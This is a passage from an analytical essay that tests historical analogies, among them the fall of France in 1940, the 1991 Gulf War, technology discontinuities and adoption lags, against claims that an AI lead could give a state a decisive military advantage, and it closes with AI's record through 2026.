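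Some historians put more weight on luck and French mistakes. Frieser argues that Germany had no master plan for a lightning war, and that its generals improvised much of the victory, sometimes by exceeding their orders. The American historian Ernest May stresses France's failure to anticipate the attack through the Ardennes. Germany had first planned to attack mainly through central Belgium, where France planned to send its best mobile forces. It changed the plan in February 1940, after a plane carrying secret papers about it came down in Belgium. During the campaign, two French mechanized divisions met two panzer divisions head-on near the Belgian town of Hannut, held them up for two days and knocked out many tanks.

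On this evidence, a war fought under the first plan might well have become a stalemate, even with the same tanks, radios and divisions on both sides. But luck alone doesn't explain the result, because reorganization had enabled Germany to exploit a large French mistake. The British also had a surprise breakthrough at Cambrai and could do little with it, whereas the panzer divisions had the equipment and training to keep going.

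Germany's advantage did not last. The RAND study concludes that the German army got motorized war right only for short campaigns and failed to prepare for a long war, in which production and supply mattered most. The Soviet Union had prepared for one. Marshal Mikhail Tukhachevsky had persuaded Stalin to fit the first Five-Year Plan to the army's needs in a long war. Stalin had him shot in 1937, and the Red Army suffered terrible defeats in 1941 and 1942, but it crushed the German army over the next two years. The British and American armies made up for poor peacetime preparation by learning in combat and acquiring huge amounts of equipment.

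Germany's early lead was enough to conquer France but not to dominate its remaining rivals. The lead fell well short of a decisive strategic advantage, though no other case in this period looked more like one at the time.

### Krepinevich on military revolutions

Krepinevich has a general explanation for how slow technical progress can end in sudden change. He defines a military revolution as armed forces putting new technology into many of their systems and combining it with new ways of fighting and new organizations, which dramatically raises their effectiveness, often tenfold or more. New technology is necessary but never sufficient. He counts as many as ten such revolutions since the fourteenth century.

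Military revolutions have taken very different amounts of time. Navies needed about half a century to get from wooden sailing ships to dreadnoughts. Nuclear weapons, the missiles to carry them and the organizations to use them took roughly 15 years. Artillery took much longer. Roger Bacon wrote down a recipe for gunpowder in 1267, and cannons appeared on European battlefields in significant numbers some sixty years later. For almost another century, besieged cities usually surrendered only when they ran out of supplies. In the 1420s, longer barrels, cheaper iron and better powder made cannons powerful enough to break down the defenses, and within a few decades castles no longer gave effective protection.

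Krepinevich argues that technology may improve for decades, but over some fairly short period armed forces recognize that their old methods no longer work, and those that can't change quickly are in serious trouble. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Signs of a Revolution* objected that the word "revolution" "implies a suddenness that isn't there". Krepinevich answers that water cools gradually but turns to ice at 32 degrees Fahrenheit.

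The comparison with water is more useful for describing the past than for forecasting, because we can measure how close water is to freezing but not how close an army is to a similar change. The French army resisted change even though France had a warning when Germany overran Poland in September 1939.

Krepinevich also argues that the early leader often loses its lead. Britain led in both tank warfare and carrier aviation after the First World War and gave up both positions. A poorer country can get ahead for a while with better ideas about organization. Japan, for example, built a first-rate carrier force with an economy less than a fifth the size of America's, but it could not keep up in a long war.

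### From codebreaking to guided bombs

Computers took about as long as engines to produce a one-sided victory. In 1944 British codebreakers began using Colossus, an electronic computer, to help read encrypted German teleprinter messages. The US Army paid for another early computer, ENIAC, to calculate tables for aiming artillery. As electronics shrank, engineers could fit them inside weapons. American aircraft first dropped laser-guided bombs in Vietnam in 1968. An aircraft shines a laser at the target, and a sensor and electronics on the bomb steer it toward the reflected light.

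This made bombing far more accurate. In the Second World War, hitting a target the size of two tennis courts took about 9,000 bombs of 2,000 pounds each. In Vietnam it took 176, and in the Gulf War it took 30 unguided bombs or, at least on paper, one laser-guided bomb.

But guided bombs were already common in the Vietnam War. Krepinevich points out that the United States dropped about 9,000 laser-guided bombs on Southeast Asia during its 1972 air operations, roughly as many as it used against Iraq in the Gulf War. The United States still failed to save South Vietnam.

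Most of the bombing in 1991 was also fairly traditional. Only about 8 percent of the munitions were guided, and American aircraft dropped 85 percent of the daily bomb tonnage that the United States had averaged against Germany and Japan, according to GAO, the auditing office of Congress. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1997) found that the Pentagon and manufacturers had overstated what the advanced weapons achieved. They had advertised one laser-guided bomb per target, but on average aircraft delivered 11 tons of guided munitions and 44 tons of unguided ones for each target they destroyed.

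### The argument over 1991

The coalition's low losses still astonished observers. Stephen Biddle, a political scientist who studies why armies win battles, counts 240 deaths among 795,000 coalition troops. Aschenbrenner gives a slightly higher count and estimates Iraqi deaths, which are much less certain, in the tens of thousands. Biddle's *Victory Misunderstood* (1996) puts the coalition's death rate at less than a tenth of Israel's in the Six-Day War of 1967 and less than a twentieth of Germany's in Poland and France in 1939 and 1940. The best published forecast before the war overestimated the losses by a factor of three, and some official projections reportedly by a factor of more than 200.

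Aschenbrenner attributes the coalition's victory in the 1991 Gulf War to a technological lead of a few decades. But Biddle argues that the coalition's technology had such extreme effects only because the Iraqis made many mistakes and the coalition's troops were skilled enough to exploit them.

Better equipment alone does not explain the low American losses. The US Marines mostly had tanks from the 1960s, without the thermal sights that let Army crews see warm objects through dust and darkness, but they lost fewer tanks than the Army. At the Army's training center in the Mojave Desert, American units with the latest tanks almost always lost to a practice enemy with simulated T-72s, the Soviet tank that Iraq's best units used.

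Skill alone can't explain the low losses either. Israel in 1967 and Britain against the Italians in North Africa in 1941 also had much better troops than their opponents, but their own death rates were at least ten times as high.

Biddle's main example is a battle on February 26, 1991, near a map line called 73 Easting. An American cavalry regiment, advancing through a sandstorm, met a brigade of Iraq's elite Republican Guard. One troop with 9 tanks and 12 other armored vehicles hit 37 Iraqi tanks and 32 other vehicles in about 40 minutes.

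The Iraqis had parked their tanks behind piles of loose sand, which revealed their positions and gave no protection. American crews saw their shells go through the sand and the vehicle behind it and keep going into the distance. The Iraqi lookouts sent no warning. After weeks of air attacks, Iraqi crews had also learned to stay out of their tanks and run to shelters when they heard explosions, so many tanks were probably empty when the ground attack began.

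Researchers from the Army and the Institute for Defense Analyses later rebuilt the battle in a computer simulation and fought it again with some of the conditions changed:

| Change | American vehicles lost |
|---|---|
| None | 2 |
| Iraqis dig in properly and receive a warning | Almost 50 |
| Iraqis dig in properly but receive no warning | 5 |
| Iraqis receive a warning but dig in badly | About 2 |
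| Americans have no thermal sights | 16 |
| Americans have no thermal sights, and Iraqis receive a warning | 39 |
| Americans have neither thermal sights nor control of the air | 40 |
| American vehicles arrive strung out | More than 25 |

When the simulated Iraqis corrected both errors, the Americans lost over 70 percent of their force despite the same technological lead. This seriously weakens the claim that a lead of a few decades is decisive regardless of the opponent. But correcting only one error hardly helped the Iraqis. *Commentary on "Victory Misunderstood"* (Biddle 1997) explains that the simulation gave the Iraqis American-level skill in everything except the deliberate errors. In the run with almost 50 American losses, then, the United States was fighting an army as skilled as its own but worse equipped.

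Aschenbrenner could accept most of this evidence, because few armies reach that near-perfect standard and a large technological lead was devastating against any opponent that fell short of it. Biddle compares new technology to a wedge because it widens the gap between skilled and unskilled armies, but he argues that it changes much less between equally skilled ones. His argument therefore weakens the Gulf War as a precedent for a contest between two competent great powers, which Aschenbrenner mostly has in mind.

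Biddle's critics offered other explanations. Thomas Keaney emphasized air power, while Thomas Mahnken and Barry Watts credited the coalition's better knowledge of what was happening on the battlefield. Daryl Press argued that either superior technology or superior skill alone would have been enough for a lopsided victory. He cited a battle at Wadi Al Batin, where the American M1 tank seemed almost invulnerable at short range. Biddle replied that at least 76 Iraqi T-72s had scored between 4 and 11 hits there at point-blank range and had still knocked out four M1s.

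Biddle also accused Press of answering an easier question. Biddle wanted to explain why coalition losses were the lowest in history, and he accepted that skill alone had given Israel a one-sided victory in 1967. For AI, though, the easier question of what makes a victory one-sided is more useful, because a state could dominate its rivals without record-low casualties. If skill alone can produce a rout, the Gulf War is weak evidence that the technological lead made the victory decisive.

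China's armed forces studied the Gulf War closely. According to The Diplomat's *What the Gulf War Teaches About the Future of War* (2018), they concluded mainly that their services needed to fight jointly, and learned less from the coalition's superior training. American confidence grew. According to NIDS's *Long-term Implications of Gulf War on US Strategy and Concepts*, the later air campaigns in the Balkans seemed to confirm that the United States could achieve its aims largely through air power, even though local ground forces were also fighting there.

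The victory gave the United States less control than its scale suggests. Saddam Hussein, the Iraqi dictator, stayed in power for another 12 years. The American lead in guided weapons lasted longer than the atomic monopoly, but it also faded. In 2025, Horowitz told ChinaTalk that advances in AI, autonomy and manufacturing, and the spread of basic precision guidance, had created an era of "precise mass", in which practically everyone could strike accurately at lower cost.

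### Sudden defeats from gradual technologies

France fell in 1940, 54 years after Benz's patent and 24 years after the first tanks. The Gulf War came 47 years after Colossus and 23 years after the first laser-guided bombs. The close match is partly due to the choice of starting points, but in both cases the technology spread for decades before a defeat that took only weeks.

AI-risk writers and defense analysts can therefore be answering different questions. A long adoption lag does not mean that an army can survive for long against a rival that has learned to use the technology first. Even if Ding and Dafoe are right that armed forces won't finish adopting AI until the 2050s, a country could lose a war to an AI-equipped rival in 2035.

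Much of the suddenness in these cases came from discovering a shift in power that had already happened. Germany spent most of the 1930s overtaking France, but neither government could be sure of the result until they fought. Peacetime estimates of military power, based on counts of tanks, aircraft or chips, can be wrong for years before a war suddenly reveals the error.

This history gives AI-risk writers reason to worry, because a sudden defeat may not require superintelligence or a burst of automated research. Fairly ordinary AI could be enough if one side reorganizes around it and the other doesn't. But the same history gives little support to the idea that the leader in the technology will win, since the leaders in 1918 were France and Britain.

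The campaigns of 1940 and 1991 were also unusual. Iran and Iraq both had tanks, aircraft and guided missiles, and they fought for eight years in the 1980s without either side winning. The two campaigns show that a slowly spreading technology can shift power quickly, but not how often such a technology leads to a rout.

### The years of preparation

Both winners had a long time to prepare. Germany formed its first panzer divisions in 1935. When German tanks drove into Austria in March 1938, nobody resisted them, but many broke down on the road. If Germany had needed to fight France that year, it would have done so with this force. Instead, the army had two more years, including a campaign in Poland, to correct its mistakes. By 1991, American forces had used laser-guided bombs for more than two decades, and the Army had trained units in the Mojave Desert since the early 1980s.

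Scenarios in which AI brings a decisive advantage usually give the leader about one to three years. In 2018 Horowitz wrote in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* that military AI had not yet reached even the stage of the first tanks in the First World War. Germany needed most of the interwar period to get from that stage to the way it fought in 1940. An army that had to make the equivalent progress with AI in three years would have to move several times faster, while engineers were improving the technology every few months.

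AI might make this possible because a developer can copy a trained model into every drone in the fleet on the same day, whereas each tank crew has to learn gunnery for itself. Once the drones exist, a skill gap that took the coalition years to build could open within weeks.

The same ability could help weaker armies. The Iraqi brigade at 73 Easting would have been much harder to surprise if its headquarters had treated silence from its lookouts as a warning, which simple software could do. An AI adviser could also have told the brigade's commander to dig his tanks in below ground level, though soldiers would still have had to do the digging. Good military AI may prevent many of the mistakes that made the fighting in 1991 so one-sided if it is cheap and widely available. But a country that has the best AI to itself may find and exploit new mistakes that its opponents don't know they are making.

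## Larger samples: sudden advances, adoption lags and forecasts by analogy

To estimate how often new technology suddenly shifts the balance of power, a forecaster needs to count the famous victories and also the failures and unremarkable cases, which are harder to find. Historians have written far more about Cortés than about the expeditions that starved, so Kokotajlo could only guess how many of those there were.

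People also forget disappointing weapons. Writers on AI would probably cite the Paris Gun if it had broken French morale. The German army used it in 1918 to shell Paris from 75 miles away, with shells that rose 25 miles. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes the gun as one of the clearest technical leaps on record. But it fired a small payload, its barrel needed frequent replacement, and it was accurate enough only for targets the size of a city.

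Defense analysts also have a selection problem. The review of 60 military innovations that left out electricity drew on what scholars had already chosen to write about, and electricity is easy to overlook because it had no single launch date or weapon. Anyone who used that list to calculate how innovations usually affect military power would omit the technology that defense analysts most often compare to AI.

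Memory can bias forecasts by analogy. Green and Armstrong (2004), in *Value of expertise for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, point out that people tend to judge an outcome likely when they can easily recall a similar one, and that memorable outcomes are usually unrepresentative.

### Counting sudden advances

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) is the most thorough count of sudden technical advances. Grace, Kokotajlo and their co-authors substantially updated it in 2020. They measured each jump by how many years ahead of the earlier trend it came.

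For example, suppose a technology stood at 600 units five years ago, had been improving by two units a year, and now stands at 800. At the old rate, the 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years, but it took five, so the advance came 95 years early. The researchers counted jumps of at least ten years and called those of at least 100 years large. They called a jump robust if, in their judgment, the earlier trend was clear enough that the new point fell well outside any plausible continuation of it.

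They examined 38 trends, ranging from the length of bridges to the strength of chess programs. Twenty trends had at least one jump of ten years or more, and 15 had a large one. Many of these came from sparse or noisy data. Only 12 trends had a jump that was both large and robust, and ten events produced all of those jumps:

| Event | Measure that jumped | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | More than 1,000 |
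| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| SS Great Eastern, 1858 | Size of ships | About 400 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of bridge spans | More than 100 |
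| Atomic bomb, 1945 | Explosive power per kilogram | About 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| A new ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Highest temperature for superconduction | 140 |

On average, a trend had about one large, robust jump per thousand years. At that rate, the chance of one in any twenty-year period is about 2 percent. This is probably too high for technology in general, because the researchers picked trends that looked likely to contain jumps. But they studied some trends for only short periods and may have missed jumps outside them. Grace concluded that large jumps were more common than she had thought, though still not very common.

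Two of the ten jumps came from the electric telegraph, so a general-purpose technology can produce a sudden advance in one use while spreading slowly through everything else. The figure of 2,085 years makes the first cable look more impressive than it was. The cable worked for about a month and took 16 hours to send 98 words. At that rate, a ship would have been faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words.

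Measuring jumps in years of earlier progress is awkward for AI because the field moves so fast. The study included two AI trends, in chess and image recognition, and found no ten-year jump in either. The most striking point in the chess data was only four years ahead of the trend. But if algorithms become three times more efficient each year, as Aschenbrenner estimates, the study would not have counted an advance that made them 81 times more efficient than the trend predicted, because that is only four years of progress.

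The data also suggest that jumps often mark the start of faster progress. Fifteen of the 38 trends had a sharp change in their growth rate, and in 14 of those, at least one such change coincided with a jump. The record temperature for superconductors, for example, went from rising 0.41 degrees a year to rising 5.7 degrees a year. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a government should worry more about the faster progress likely to follow a rival's sudden advance in AI than about the size of the advance.

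### Explosive power and cost

Whether the atomic bomb was a sudden advance depends on the measure. One measure is how many kilograms of TNT it takes to match one kilogram of an explosive. This figure rose from around 0.5 to 2 over about a thousand years, then reached about 4,500 with the first nuclear weapons, because nuclear reactions release vastly more energy than chemical ones. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* puts the jump at around 7,000 years of progress, or more than 3,000 with different assumptions about the earlier trend.

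The jump disappears when the measure is cost:

| Explosive | Cost per ton of TNT equivalent, in 2014 dollars |
|---|---|
| Ammonium nitrate, 1920 | $5,600 |
| TNT, 1920 | $10,500 |
| Atomic bomb, 1946, cost of making one more | $16,800 |
| Atomic bomb, 1946, including the whole Manhattan Project | $111,000 |
| American plan for 3,000 weapons, 2013 | $400 |

These estimates are weak. The cost of making one more bomb comes from an anecdote about the Nagasaki mission. An admiral asked the pilot what his bomb had cost, and the pilot answered about $25 million. That is about $335 million in 2014 money, for a bomb equal to 20,000 tons of TNT. The figures for conventional bombs are too low because they cover only the explosive. Still, nothing here suggests that the first atomic bombs were a cheap way to destroy things.

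Power per kilogram determined how much damage one aircraft could do if it got through, while cost affected how much destruction the United States could threaten in total. Considering cost makes it less surprising that the United States gained so little from its atomic monopoly, which we would expect to have been overwhelming if we looked only at power per kilogram.

AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* suggests that cost might change more smoothly because people search hard for improvements in whatever they care about most, and there are usually plenty of small ones to find. The larger data set gives this some support, since individual features of products, such as the size of a ship, had 4.6 jumps per trend, compared with 0.7 for everything else.

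Writers on AI can make progress look sudden or gradual in the same way, by choosing to report either the score on one difficult test or the cost of doing a useful job. The balance of power depends on a state's ability to win a war with losses it will accept. That ability is broader than either measure, and none of the 38 trends tracked it.

### Large jumps with small effects

The SS Great Eastern weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, and no one built a larger one for about forty years. It was a commercial failure. Its owners never filled its cargo holds, and a boiler explosion on its first voyage killed six people. The owners sold it after years of losses, and it was then used to lay the second transatlantic telegraph cable.

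The first intercontinental missile is a more relevant case, because it worked. In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested a rocket that could carry a weapon across an ocean at about 10,000 knots, when the fastest aircraft in the data flew at 288. This speed was centuries ahead of the trend, and it cut the time needed to deliver a weapon between Moscow and New York from about 14 hours to 24 minutes. Yet Norris found that five years later, in the Cuban missile crisis, only the United States had mature nuclear forces.

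The missile also illustrates how gradual progress can cause a jump. It has no power for most of its flight, so it must be moving at around 7,000 knots or it will fall into the sea. Rockets could get faster every year without setting any record for crossing the Atlantic, until one was fast enough to cross at all. The same had happened with aircraft. The Wright brothers' first plane could already fly about as fast as an ocean liner, but planes could not yet cover the 1,600 miles between the continents. By the time John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew across in a modified bomber in 1919, planes had improved so much that theirs flew about four times as fast as the best liner.

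Grace thinks people could have predicted the missile's jump by watching how quickly rockets were improving. That gives forecasters a sign to look for, which Krepinevich's comparison with freezing water did not. The sign would be an ability that is already impressive but useless in war because something else is missing. Military AI, for example, might lack reliability when an enemy jams signals and feeds it false information. A system that had improved at planning for years could then become dangerous soon after engineers fixed that weakness.

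### How long new technology takes to reach other countries

Ding and Dafoe base their forty-year timetable on one technology, electricity. Comin and Hobijn (2008), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, estimated adoption lags for 15 technologies in 166 countries between 1820 and 2003, including steamships, telephones, cars and the internet. Their lag runs from a technology's invention to its adoption in a given country, so it starts before the first practical use and can end long before the technology is in widespread effective use.

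They rarely had records of the year in which a country adopted a technology, so they inferred the year from how its use grew. Use tends to grow steeply soon after a technology arrives and then level off. If shipping tonnage was rising steeply in one country but had flattened in another, the first probably adopted steamships later.

The average adoption lag was 47 years (45 in the published version, Comin and Hobijn 2010), and half of the lags were under 35 years. For each decade later that a technology was invented, countries adopted it 4.3 years faster on average. Lags shortened at almost the same pace before and after 1950, so computers and globalization did not start the decline.

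Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a working paper for the UN's intellectual property agency, extended the work to 31 technologies in 139 countries. They found an average lag of 41 years, with enormous variation:

| Technology | Year of invention | Average lag in years |
|---|---|---|
| Telegraph | 1835 | 51 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 |
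| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 |
| Electric cars | 1973 | 37 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 |

This table seems to strongly favor a short lag for AI, a digital technology that spreads over the internet. I think the lag will be short for the first stage of adoption, when people in a country start to use AI.

The later stages are less certain because the 4G figure counts everyone within reach of a signal, whether or not they use it, and because 4G built on existing mobile networks.

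The choice of starting date can also make a lag misleading. Fink and colleagues count electric cars from a prototype that General Motors showed in 1973, decades before anyone sold them in large numbers. AI would be one of the slowest technologies in the table if its lag were counted from the first AI programs of the 1950s, but one of the fastest if it were counted from ChatGPT.

These data leave out failures too, because Fink and colleagues chose major technologies that both rich and poor countries had widely adopted. The averages also cover the whole world, but military power depends on a few countries that usually adopt early. Comin and Hobijn found that the United States and Britain adopted new technologies much faster than other countries. A world average of 41 or 47 years is therefore a poor forecast for the American or Chinese armed forces.

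Fink and colleagues found that once developing economies had a technology, they used it about 53 percent as intensively as advanced economies did. For inventions from before 1990, adoption delays shrank over time, but the gap in intensity of use grew. This pattern fits both sides of the argument, Horowitz's expectation that commercial technology spreads quickly and Ding and Dafoe's warning that having a technology is not the same as using it well. Mobile networks are an exception, since developing economies have caught up with or passed the advanced ones.

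### Why advanced weapons are hard to copy

Weapons may have moved in the opposite direction from mobile networks. In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli argue that weapons have become so much more complex that copying them no longer saves much time or money. They contrast Germany's quick response to Dreadnought with China's long struggle to match American stealth fighters.

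Small defects matter more in such machines. In The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019), the two point out that even a 0.1 percent chance of engine failure is unacceptable in a fighter with only one engine, such as the American F-35. They thought China was behind in engines and aerospace software as well as stealth.

Much of the necessary knowledge also exists only in the heads and habits of experienced engineers. In War on the Rocks, Gilli and Gilli quote former Secretary of Defense Ashton Carter and his co-authors: "what cannot be written down can hardly be stolen." This would explain why a country can steal the plans for a fighter and still fail to build a good aircraft.

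Their claim is contested, and Horowitz was one of two scholars who responded to it in *Correspondence* (2019). Two rivalries are also a small sample for a general trend, and the choice of weapons matters. Stealth fighters are among the hardest machines to build, but cheap drones have spread to dozens of armed forces and groups, so the trend toward complexity can't apply to every weapon.

The argument applies less to AI models than to weapons designed with AI's help. A thief who copies a trained model needs little unwritten knowledge to run it, but building such a weapon would still take engines, materials and people who know how to make them work together. A leader might therefore lose its advantage in AI models within months but keep its advantage in the most complex weapons for years. The advantage in weapons would shrink if a rival could use AI to work out what its engineers had never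 learned.

### How well analogies forecast

Leaders have long used precedents to make decisions about war. The political scientist Yuen Foong Khong studied American decisions on Vietnam in *Analogies at War* (1992). *Structured Analogies for Forecasting* (Green and Armstrong, 2004) reports his conclusion that most decisions early in the war relied on forecasts from analogies.

Munich and Korea were two of the main analogies. At Munich in 1938, Britain and France let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia, and within a year he had started the Second World War. American officials took this as a warning against giving way in Vietnam. In Korea, American troops had saved the South from a communist invasion, which suggested that intervention could work. But China had entered that war as American troops neared its border. Khong argues that the memory of this helps explain why President Johnson bombed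 North Vietnam and sent troops to the South but did not invade the North.

George Ball, a senior State Department official, objected that South Vietnam lacked the stable government South Korea had had. He thought France's defeat in Vietnam in 1954 was a better guide. Johnson's advisers knew about that case but gave it less weight.

Green and Armstrong suspected that people usually find one analogy that supports their forecast and then stop looking. Their example is an American agency that approved an oil refinery in Maine after comparing it with the port of Milford Haven in Wales. The port had not operated long enough to prove it was safe, and in 1996 a supertanker ran aground nearby and spilled 70,000 tonnes of oil.

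Looking at more cases can greatly improve a forecast. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman once worked with a small team designing a school curriculum, and the members expected to finish their proposal in 18 to 30 months. He then asked the most experienced member to think of similar projects. The man recalled that about 40 percent of such teams had given up and that none of the others had finished in less than seven years, and Kahneman's team ended up taking eight.

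Green and Armstrong tested whether using analogies more systematically improves forecasts. They emailed experts short descriptions of eight real conflicts, most disguised, with three to six possible outcomes for each. Some experts just picked an outcome. Others listed as many similar cases as they could, rated each case's similarity from 0 to 10, and chose the possible outcome closest to how each case had ended. The researchers then took the outcome matched to the case the expert had rated most similar as the forecast.

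| Conflict | Guessing | Unaided experts | Structured analogies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two countries near war over a dam | 33% | 50% | 92% |
| Athletes threaten to strike over pay | 25% | 18% | 57% |
| Nurses threaten more strikes | 33% | 73% | 57% |
| Hostile takeover of a telephone company | 25% | 0% | 8% |
| Average of all eight conflicts | 28% | 32% | 46% |

Structured analogies did better in seven of the eight conflicts. Accuracy reached 60 percent among experts who thought of at least two cases and had direct experience of the closest one. Discussing the problem with other people did not help.

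The experiment has important limits. The researchers did not randomly assign experts to the two methods. Of the 106 unaided forecasts, 44 came from experts who were asked for analogies but could not think of any, although these forecasts were slightly more accurate than the other unaided ones. Only one of the eight conflicts was between countries. The experts also chose from a short list of outcomes, and nobody can write such a list for superintelligence with much confidence. The best results came from experts with direct experience of their closest analogy, and no forecaster today has that experience of the fall of Tenochtitlan.

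In their companion paper, Green and Armstrong found that novices were right 29 percent of the time, almost as often as unaided experts. Experts with less than five years' experience did slightly better than those with more. The researchers also asked some students to imagine 100 similar situations and estimate how many would end in each way. These students were right 33 percent of the time, the same as students who chose the outcome they thought most likely. Unlike Kahneman's colleague, who could remember real projects, the students had to invent their cases, so an imagined base rate may be no better than a guess.

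### The case against AI analogies

In *Against most AI risk analogies*, Matthew Barnett, who also disputed Kokotajlo's account of disease in the conquests, argues that people often treat analogies as arguments when they are only illustrations. An analogy can give the impression that its author has a specific, credible model of how AI will behave, even when no such model exists.

Barnett also thinks AI-risk writers apply a double standard. They readily reject comparisons between advanced AI and Google Maps, because programmers designed Google Maps line by line and nobody designs a modern AI system that way. But many of them accept the analogy that superintelligence would be to humans as humans are to chimpanzees. He asks whether that analogy is much better, since nobody trained humans on data or chose which of them to keep running.

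Barnett's objection applies less to existence proofs, such as Kokotajlo's use of the conquistadors. *Analogy bank for AI safety* gives the example of cigarettes, which show that a technology can do more harm than good even though they have almost nothing else in common with AI. The objection applies fully to arguments by analogy, such as the claim that a lead in AI would be decisive because the coalition's lead was decisive in 1991.

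Matthijs Maas, who compiled the Institute for Law & AI's list of 55 analogies, also worries about their careless use, because the choice of metaphor can affect which laws and policies seem reasonable. But he does not propose giving up analogies, and he doubts that anyone could stop using them.

Forecasters who don't cite precedents usually still rely on them. Aschenbrenner's estimate of the speed of automated research extends a trend in algorithms from the previous few years, on the assumption that those years are a good guide to the next ones. Any estimate of how long a robot factory would take to build draws on experience with other factories. When a writer names the precedent, critics can check it, as Biddle did when he simulated the battle of 73 Easting again with better-prepared Iraqis.

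## What AI's own record shows so far

Precedents are most useful while a technology has no record of its own. By December 2026, four years after OpenAI released ChatGPT, AI had a short record, and armed forces had used it in two large wars. In Ukraine, engineers put it into cheap drones. In the war that the United States and Israel fought against Iran from February 28 to April 8, 2026, it helped American planners choose targets. This evidence is enough for early answers to the five questions about jumps, leads, copying, complementary changes and control.

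### Steep gains on particular tasks

AI has improved fairly steadily on broad measures. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored about seven points higher than its earlier model o3, and GPT-5.5 scored about eight points higher than GPT-5.

Progress on single tasks has been much less even. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI systems complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best system scored 2.5 percent. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for its model Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, scores on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly photos rose from 28 to 80 percent in ten months.

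Steady improvement can produce a leap like this when a single mistake spoils the result. Suppose a project has 20 steps that must all go right. An AI that gets each step right 83 percent of the time finishes about 2 percent of such projects. At 96 percent per step, it finishes about 44 percent.

Mathematics changed even faster. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the company's AI, Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem from 1859 about prime numbers. *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, a December 2026 analysis on LessWrong, found that 32 of the 100 open problems mathematicians discuss most were solved in six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than were solved from 1992 to 2025. At the old rate, it would have taken over 34 years, so by AI Impacts' way of measuring jumps, the wave came more than 33 years early. But the wave consisted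 of many separate results, so it looks more like a change in the rate of progress than a single jump.

Gains like these may not carry over to a battlefield, where an enemy will try to make the AI fail, because nobody is trying to sabotage a freelance project or a proof. Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, recalls that US Marines got past an AI surveillance camera with simple tricks such as posing as trees or moving inside cardboard boxes. Small drones also can't carry powerful computers, and the best object-detection software that runs on such small devices performs roughly 30 percent worse than the laboratory versions.

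### How long the leaders stay ahead

Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier of its index since 2023 has come from the United States. Chinese models have trailed by an average of 7 months, with a range of 4 to 14. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) found that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trailed by an average of four months in early 2026, up from three in an October 2025 study. By comparison, Germany took almost three years to match HMS Dreadnought, and the Soviet Union took four years to match the atomic bomb.

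Other measures make the Chinese lag look smaller. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) puts the performance gap at about 3 percent, the lowest on record. Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, immediately ranked third on an independent index, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026).

But the real lag is probably longer than the public figures suggest. *How far behind are open models?* compares scores on public tests with scores on private ones, which developers cannot see in advance. It concludes that public tests understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. If that applies to the four-month figure, the true lag is closer to eight months.

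The leading companies also have unreleased models. OpenAI used one to produce hundreds of mathematics manuscripts in October 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI have delayed or restricted powerful models because they feared criminals would use them for cyberattacks. A government with access to these models could have a longer lead than any public comparison shows.

#### Copying through the front door

A rival can copy some of a model's abilities without stealing its files, through a technique called distillation. The rival sends the model a huge number of questions, collects the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all reported foreign competitors doing this on a large scale, against their terms of service.

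Scharre, a defense analyst at the Center for a New American Security, argues (2026) that distillation effectively cancels the American advantage in the most advanced AI. That seems too strong, because Chinese models still trail, and the figures for the lag don't separate what Chinese companies learned from American models from what they worked out themselves. Distillation also requires access to the stronger model's answers, so it can't work on a model that its developer keeps to itself.

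Withholding a model delays rivals but probably doesn't stop them. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark estimated in April 2026 that the most advanced hacking abilities of the time would be openly available within 12 to 18 months. Scharre thinks stretching a three-month lead to 18 months is worthwhile because it would give armed forces and security experts time to prepare.

#### Renting chips from abroad

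The United States both loosened and tightened its controls on advanced chips in 2026. In January the Trump administration approved the sale of Nvidia's H200 chip to China. The older export controls had let Chinese companies use advanced chips in other countries' data centers over the internet. A new rule in November closed this gap by requiring a license for advanced chips that go into data centers supplying significant computing power to Chinese companies.

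The gap shows a weakness in the comparison between chips and uranium. A country must have uranium to put it in a bomb, but it can use chips that never cross its border. Inspectors therefore need to know who is using each data center as well as where the chips are.

Ahmed (2026) reports in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that chip controls and a crackdown on distillation could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind. That is only two months more than the average lag since 2023. Chips may matter more for how much AI a country can run than for how good its models are. Scharre compares total computing power to manufacturing capacity in the industrial age. If two countries had equally good models but one could run ten times as many copies, that country would be stronger.

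### From access to use

More than a billion people, about one in eight worldwide, use AI four years after ChatGPT appeared. About twenty years after the invention of the light bulb, only 3 percent of American homes had electric light. The first stage of adoption has been much faster for AI, mainly because people already had phones, computers and internet connections.

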